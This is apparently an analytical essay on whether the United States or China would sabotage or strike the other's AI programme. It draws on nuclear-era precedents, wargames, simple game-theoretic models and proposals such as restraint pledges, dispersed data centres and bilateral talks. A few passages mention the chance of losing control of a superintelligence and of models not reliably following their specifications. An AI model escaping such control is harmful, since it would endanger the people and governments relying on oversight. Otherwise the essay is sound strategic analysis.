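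The risk was probably higher than Kennedy's advisers knew. Soviet forces in Cuba were four times as large as American intelligence had estimated, and they had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons that it had largely missed. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane without Khrushchev's permission. An invasion could have led to nuclear war even if neither leader wanted one.

The Cuban missile crisis makes it harder to argue that a nuclear power would never risk war over a rival's AI programme. It also suggests that such a government would begin with a measure that killed no one and could be tightened or lifted. American export controls on chips are the nearest equivalent for AI.

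### States without nuclear weapons

Governments have been much more willing to attack when the target could not hit back with nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq. Israel wanted to attack before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little in response. In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in a similar air strike, and Syria did not retaliate.

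The raid on Osirak delayed one route to a bomb but may have led Iraq to pursue another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraq's programme, argues that Saddam Hussein had no full weapons programme before the attack and secretly began one after it. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium at sites that foreign intelligence had mostly failed to find. A state might similarly rebuild a damaged AI programme with more money and better concealment.

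The same caution applies to Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three sites on 22 June, including the enrichment plant buried under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, but gave warning before its one missile attack on an American base, in Qatar. The fighting stopped within two weeks.

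American officials gave estimates that differed by years for how long the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme, even though it was the most heavily studied in the world. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years, probably closer to two. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. His inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

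The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. They were evidently not content to rely on whatever delay they had achieved. This time Iran's retaliation reached much further, including to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

North Korea shows that a state can deter an attack without nuclear weapons, or with very few. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where North Korea could make plutonium. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The administration prepared to reinforce its troops and pursue sanctions, then accepted a negotiated freeze. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

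In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so, then tested what distinguished these pairs of states from others. A state was more likely to attack, or to seriously consider it, if the two states had fought each other before, if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged sharply. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will accept substantial harm to their own interests to stop a programme they find threatening enough.

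This finding can be consistent with the great powers' restraint because the dataset includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, and its targets did not yet have nuclear weapons. How threatened a government feels may explain why its leaders consider an attack, while the likely retaliation better explains whether they approve it.

The United States and China meet most of the conditions for considering an attack. They fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests diverge over Taiwan and much else. Only the United States, however, would be facing a highly autocratic state. If the pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on China would be more likely than the reverse.

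### What officials do in exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack an AI programme, so researchers have asked officials and experts to act out similar crises. RAND runs the largest known series, called "Day After AGI". Girven, who works on the project, reported that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. Each session lasted two hours, and the players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies an average of about 13 players per session.

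*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players acted as senior American officials and had to recommend a policy to the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. At the start, intelligence agencies reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

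The players often wanted to speed up American AI. They recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check claims about AGI for itself, because they had to judge the credibility of both the Chinese timetable and the American company.

The players disagreed most about China. Those who thought that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise US-China relations. They also wanted to act so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. The key takeaways record no recommendation to attack Chinese laboratories, though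 some players wanted to "counter China's AI progress".

Findings from a longer-running game are broadly similar. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, over four years. The paper reports that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Since these findings come from the facilitators' observations, they could partly reflect how the designers built the game.

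Such exercises are poor evidence of how likely an attack is. Girven says RAND's aim is "not prediction but preparedness". A player who recommends a reckless policy faces no consequences, and a two-hour session leaves out the weeks of argument, leaks and pressure from allies that a real decision would involve. RAND's players in Two Moonshots took only the American side. An American playing a Chinese leader would have told us little anyway, since analysts in Washington disagree about whether China's leaders take AGI seriously.

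Role-play is still some guide to behaviour. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of American Cold War wargames and found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as real presidents have been. RAND's results also fit the record of the 1960s. Kennedy and Bundy, who expected a Chinese bomb to transform Asia, looked for ways to destroy the programme, while Robert Johnson, who expected it to change little, advised against doing so. Exercises may therefore be a fairly good way to learn which beliefs make officials more aggressive, though not how many officials will hold those beliefs in a crisis.

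### How far the comparison holds

Three decisions not to attack a great power's nuclear programme are very little evidence that governments will usually hold back. If governments in that position attacked half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of three decisions in a row not to attack. The decisions were also not independent, since the officials who debated China's programme in the 1960s knew that the United States had come to tolerate the Soviet one.

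The record is also selective. Foster's interview about Kennedy did not become public until 1994, thirty years after he gave it, so governments could be having similar discussions about AI now without outsiders knowing. The most successful threats may also be missing from the record, because if Debs and Monteiro are right, a state will not start a programme when it expects a rival to see it and attack.

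An attack on an AI programme would harm civilian life more than one on a bomb programme. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, whereas the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Bombing Lanzhou would have harmed little besides China's weapons programme, but bombing a large American AI campus would also disrupt businesses and hospitals outside the race, perhaps including some in the attacker's own country. Private companies would own most of the targets, and many of their investors and customers would be foreign.

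The earlier governments also had more time. Mao authorised China's programme in January 1955, and China tested its first bomb almost ten years later. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations could argue for more than three years about whether to attack the programme, change their minds and still have time to do it. A government that believed a rival would finish AGI within months might have to act on its first assessment, made when it was most frightened, before anyone had written the equivalent of Robert Johnson's paper.

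They also had less to fear, since a few Chinese bombs could not have disarmed the United States. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". No government in these cases thought that, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a state with that belief would act.

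History is least helpful on whether a weaker state would attack a stronger one. The United States in 1946 and 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 were all stronger than the state whose programme they considered destroying. So were the attackers of Iraq, Syria and Iran, at least in the weapons that mattered. They could wait because they would still be ahead, or at least safe, if they did nothing. China would be in a different position if it feared subjection by American AI. Japan did attack a stronger country in 1941, partly because it expected the balance of power to get steadily worse, but the United States had no nuclear weapons then.

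## Why a leader without a decisive lead may face worse incentives

The United States could tolerate a Soviet bomb, and then a Chinese one, because it expected to stay far stronger whatever happened. A country that leads in AI by a few months may not be ahead next year. It may fear both being overtaken and being attacked, but because it can't disarm its rival, it may be unable to attack safely itself.

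A country with a narrow lead may face worse incentives than one with a decisive advantage. The decisive leader would endanger other countries more but have less to fear, whereas whatever the narrow leader does about one fear tends to add to another. If it speeds up to avoid being overtaken, it gives its rival more reason to attack. If it slows down to reassure the rival, it may lose the lead. If it attacks the rival's programme, it runs a risk of nuclear war that only a decisive advantage would have removed.

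### Decisive lead, narrow lead and parity

The table compares the three positions. At parity there is no leader, so the last row describes either state.

| Position | Reasons to attack | Reasons to race | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | It could stop a challenger at a bearable risk | Weak, because it can block any challenger that gets close | It can get much of what it wants by threats, and its public may object to an unprovoked war |
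| Narrow lead | It might keep a superiority it is about to lose, but at the risk of its cities | Strong, because the challenger is close and a decisive lead would end its fears | Racing alarms the rival, and it could probably live with parity |
| Parity | The other state may pull ahead | Strong, because a small gain would put it in front | Both could stop at the same point, with neither giving up a lead |

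The inequality used earlier can roughly measure a state's incentive to attack by giving the highest risk of nuclear retaliation at which an attack would still be worthwhile. This example keeps the original figures and assumes a 25% chance that one of the two states will gain a decisive advantage if nobody attacks. It also assumes that the states are equally likely to gain that advantage at parity, and that a state with a narrow lead is four times as likely to gain it as its rival.

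| Situation | Highest risk the trailing state would accept | Highest risk the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Narrow lead | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow lead, and the leader minds losing it twice as much | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Lead very likely (80%) to become decisive | 27.8% | Never pays |

When the lead is narrow, much of the fear shifts from the leader to its rival. The middle estimate of the nuclear risk from a conventional strike, given in the section on retaliation, was 2%, so the leader in the second row would do better not to attack the challenger. The leader in the third row would attack, even though its rival is no more dangerous, because this leader cares more about staying ahead.

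Parity is also unsafe, because both states would attack at a 2% risk. But if the chance of anyone gaining a decisive advantage were 10% instead of 25%, neither would attack at that risk, whether they were at parity or one had a narrow lead.

### Why a narrow lead may also calm the rival

A leading state that can't disarm its rival also threatens it less. If Chinese leaders were sure that American AI could never neutralise their nuclear forces, they would have little reason to risk a war to stop it, and the American fear of attack would be largely groundless.

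Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how likely the rival thinks the leader is to gain a decisive advantage. At a 2% risk of nuclear war, the rival in the example should attack only if it puts that chance above about 8%. The threshold rises to about 31% if it considers nuclear war five times as bad as subjection. The calming effect is stronger when the rival's estimate is below the threshold. Otherwise, the leader is right to fear an attack, even if it knows that its own lead will never be decisive.

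Whether the leader should attack depends on how much it minds losing first place. If it sees a 5% chance that the challenger would go on to subjugate it, it should attack only if it considers losing its lead at least 13% as bad as subjugation. This threshold rises to 34% if nuclear war is five times as bad as subjugation. A government that sees AI as one industry among many would be well below either threshold, but one that has told its voters that the winner of the AI race wins everything might not be.

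That kind of talk also affects the rival. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese and Russian officials can read this too, and it doesn't help much that Amodei runs a private company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

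In a close race, the rival may also refrain from attacking because it thinks it could still win and so has something to lose by starting a war. Katzke and Futerman think this is one of the few conditions under which a country could race without provoking an attack. They don't find it reassuring, because both states would then put nearly everything into speed and leave no time for safety.

### An attack to keep a monopoly

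Two RAND researchers have studied directly whether the danger comes more from ahead or from behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assume that progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would do to international stability. They expect the pressure to attack to depend on four variables:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift;
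- how well preventive measures would work;
- what those measures would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

Most of these variables correspond to terms in the inequality. The last one is an addition, because the inequality is based on the assumption that a state with a decisive advantage would use it. A government that expected its rival to be a tolerable hegemon would have much less reason to attack.

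Burdette and Demelash find the odds of an attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 430* that this comes down to whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will transform everything. In Clark's view, this is awkward for people who advise governments, because the better they explain how powerful AGI could be, the more reason they may give a leader to attack.

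Burdette and Demelash then examine three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to the use of force. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive "attacks" instead of preventive "war". The change is sensible because sabotage or a single strike need not start a war.

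The overall probability is low because leaders must hold several beliefs at once. They must expect a decisive and irreversible shift of power, think the rival intends to exploit it, and believe that force can prevent the shift without causing the general war they fear. If each belief independently had a 50% chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

The comparison between the two kinds of attack is more surprising, because in the tables above the trailing state usually has the stronger motive. But those figures use the same 40% chance of success for both sides, and a state that already had AGI might do better. It could use AGI to find targets and plan cyberattacks, and it would know from its own experience what its rival was about to acquire. If these advantages doubled its chance of success to 80%, a leader with a narrow lead would accept a nuclear risk of up to 6.6%, slightly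 more than the 6.2% its rival would accept. The finding therefore seems plausible, provided that AGI improves the means of attack before it provides a defence against retaliation.

A country could have a monopoly on AGI for a year and still lack a decisive advantage, for example because it couldn't stop a rival's missiles. Burdette and Demelash's finding would apply to that country too, so it somewhat supports the worry about a narrow lead. But they compare small risks by judgement, and there is no record of AGI monopolies to check that judgement against.

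### Copeland on states that fear decline

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a similar argument about great powers in general. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that the states that start major wars are typically dominant military powers that fear steep and lasting decline. Rising states have reason to wait, because they expect to be stronger later. His cases run from ancient Greece to the Cold War, and include Germany in 1914, which had the best army in Europe but expected Russia to overtake it.

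Two details of the theory matter for AI. Copeland thinks decline most alarms a state that is ahead in military power but behind in the economic resources and population that produce it, because such a state can't expect to recover. He also thinks that when there are several great powers, only a state much stronger than each of the others can hope to win a war, since it may have to fight them all. When there are only two, even a state merely equal to its rival may risk war.

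The United States fits part of this description. It leads in AI and has the stronger armed forces, but China has well over twice its electricity generating capacity and a much larger manufacturing sector. If American leaders thought AGI would mostly benefit whichever country could build the most robots and power stations, they might believe that if they lost their lead, they would never regain it. If they thought computing power mattered most, they would have less reason to worry, because the United States has several times as much as China.

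Copeland's theory is harder to apply when both states have nuclear weapons. The dominant states he describes expected to have a fair chance of winning, but a leader that can't disarm its rival has no such chance in an all-out war. His theory partly allows for this, because a declining state can take a harder line and accept a greater risk that a crisis will get out of control, without deliberately starting a war. He interprets American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis this way. For AI, this suggests that a worried leader would try embargoes, sabotage and ultimatums well before it launched missiles.

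The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war, and the Soviet Union declined in the 1980s and then collapsed without attacking anyone to prevent it. These cases don't refute Copeland, who argues only that decline makes war more likely, but they are reasons not to assume that a declining leader will probably attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman focus mainly on the leader's temptation to race. The usual argument for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises. If both are true, the United States can't let China build superintelligence first.

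But if both are true, China can't let the United States get there first either. An American project would threaten China's survival, so China would have good reason to sabotage or attack it before completion. The beliefs that justify the race also make it likely to provoke an attack, which is the trap in the paper's title. Katzke and Futerman add that a technology able to overwhelm any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power over their own country.

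They consider three reasons China might not try to stop a US project. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing the United States to build it. The project might be secret, but it would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay hidden. Or China might expect to win, which requires the dangerously close race already described.

Espionage makes the leader's position harder. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. Preventing that theft gives China a stronger reason to use force. It also tends to concentrate work at a few guarded sites, which a single attack could destroy more easily.

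The argument about Chinese ignorance is the weakest step. An American government could consistently believe that superintelligence would be decisive and that China did not yet know it. It might still race because it expected China to realise this in two years, or because it wanted the wealth and military strength for itself. It would escape the trap only while China remained unconvinced, and a successful American project would be the most convincing evidence China could get.

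A leader that doesn't expect a decisive advantage has less reason to think its rival will attack, but it loses the main argument for racing regardless of the risks. Katzke and Futerman note that a country can pursue a general technological lead without a crash programme for superintelligence. But the two efforts can look the same from abroad, since both involve building very large data centres.

They give an example of how fear of being overtaken can outweigh caution. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that, if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with a result just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will build the superintelligence, because that is the smaller risk.

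Even so, Katzke and Futerman deny that racing is inevitable. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

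That standard is easy to meet because they give racing alone a low value. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back in order to hold back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the second state also benefits once it adopts the technology. The larger that benefit, the less either state gains by being first, so cooperation should be easier if nobody expects a decisive advantage. Root also finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to his game could create conditions for cooperation.

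### Whether the leader would expect an attack

A leader could understand all of this and still doubt that its rival would act, because the rival would be risking nuclear war over a forecast. Chinese experts also seem less convinced than American ones that a decisive moment is coming. Delaney gives reasons to think they may never be convinced, including the difficulty of neutralising a nuclear arsenal before its owner notices and intervenes.

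In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as their own. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see a state bidding for total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage of that bid as self-defence. If Beijing agrees, it will find an attack easier to justify than Washington expects.

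Both sides may be right about different people, since analysts can be alert to a danger that their leaders choose to ignore. What Chinese leaders have tolerated so far is a poor guide to what they will tolerate later, because a startling breakthrough could change their estimate of the danger within weeks. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence.

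The trap therefore doesn't restrain a leader that expects no attack, but the danger remains. Such a leader will race, and will see little reason to protect its data centres or reassure anyone.

### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest propose that the United States demonstrate restraint by convincing its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling". The United States could then keep its lead while giving its adversaries less to fear.

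They identify two obstacles. The first is the power-shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The second is the type-shift problem. Even a sincere promise could fail if intentions changed, either because a new president took office or because the same president became more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

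Their model gives a condition for the rival to hold back. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive by the time it has its decisive advantage. Let *c* be the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and *V*_B its loss if the leader tramples it. The rival holds back only if:

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B

In the earlier numerical example, the rival loses 7 on average if it attacks with a 2% nuclear risk, and 100 if it is subjugated. It would hold back only if it put the chance that America would change its mind at 7% or less, and few governments would trust another that much.

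But the model assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and that a preventive war is certain to prevent this. If the rival sees only a 20% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it can tolerate a 35% chance that the leader would abuse that advantage. If an attack also has only a 40% chance of working, the tolerable chance of abuse rises to about 88%. Patell and Guest also argue in general terms that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure what AI will make possible. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. Restraint therefore suits a narrow lead better than the decisive lead Patell and Guest designed it for.

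A leader's promise of restraint has to carry a penalty for aggression itself. In Patell and Guest's model, that penalty must be at least as large as everything an aggressive leader could gain by breaking its word. Spending money to look peaceful would not work. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the same amount and wait.

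Some of the proposed measures are fairly modest. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand a larger say in the use of force. Both measures would be easy to get round. Developers can't yet make models follow a specification reliably, and the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. One past war powers bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over sooner.

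A more drastic measure would be for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The host might struggle to keep the chips from a superpower, and chips abroad may be within range of a third party's drones, as the strikes on Amazon showed. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the American arsenal and nobody could trigger them by faking an attack. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

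A signal can also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly adopted strict rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon was about to acquire such weapons.

### Promising not to attack, and being able to survive an attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI and cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The main element is resilience, so that neither state could expect to get away with an attack.

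A pledge of this kind mainly eases the leader's fear of being attacked. It does less for a rival that fears subjection, because a government in that position would probably break the pledge. Mazarr argues that AI will advance too gradually and unevenly for such a moment to arrive, though he concedes that a single, profound threshold could change everything. His plan also calls for the United States not to let anyone gain a significant lead over it. That would reassure Washington, but Beijing might find it hard to distinguish from racing.

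Frelinger and Mueller rely less on promises. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and would develop ways to counter new weapons that adversaries build with AI. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. They take the idea from the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once their nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

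Dispersing and hardening data centres makes a rival's attack less likely to succeed. If these measures cut the chance of success from 40% to 10%, a rival that saw a 20% chance of a decisive advantage would no longer gain by attacking, however low the nuclear risk. A rival that saw an 80% chance of a decisive advantage would accept a nuclear risk of only 3.2%, down from 27.8%. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, if the path to AGI depends on very large ones.

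A leader that expects the countermeasures to cope with whatever its challenger invents has less to fear, so it has less reason to attack when the challenger catches up and less reason to race. Rideout is therefore the only one of these proposals that addresses all the worries of a country with a narrow lead, and that country can begin without anyone else's agreement.

Spreading AI facilities across many sites may protect them from missiles but make theft easier, because dispersed sites are harder to guard against spies. The work would take years, and a rival might decide to attack before it was finished. Resilience would protect a leader making a real bid for dominance just as well as one that was not. A rival that had counted on sabotage as a last resort would lose that option and might want some assurance in return.

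### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Such an assurance would require some kind of dialogue. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current round of contact began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to have officials set up further talks. That agreement did not commit either country to limit its AI or to leave the other's data centres alone.

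Talks could still affect the rival's calculation by changing its estimate of what the leader is doing. Officials could explain why a new data centre was going up, warn each other about accidents, or say which kinds of project would alarm them most. Patell and Guest call private assurances "cheap talk", because a government that planned to dominate its rival would offer them too. But they think regular meetings help with the type-shift problem, because officials who meet every few months can notice if the other side's aims are changing. The meetings would also give the leader some idea of whether its rival believed its promises, which it might otherwise learn only when the rival attacked.

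American officials can't describe every system that private companies are testing, and may not know about some of them. Chinese officials may doubt what they are told. Once both governments relied on the talks, each would see a cancelled meeting as a warning. The leader would have the most reason to withhold information in the months before a breakthrough, when its rival would need it most.
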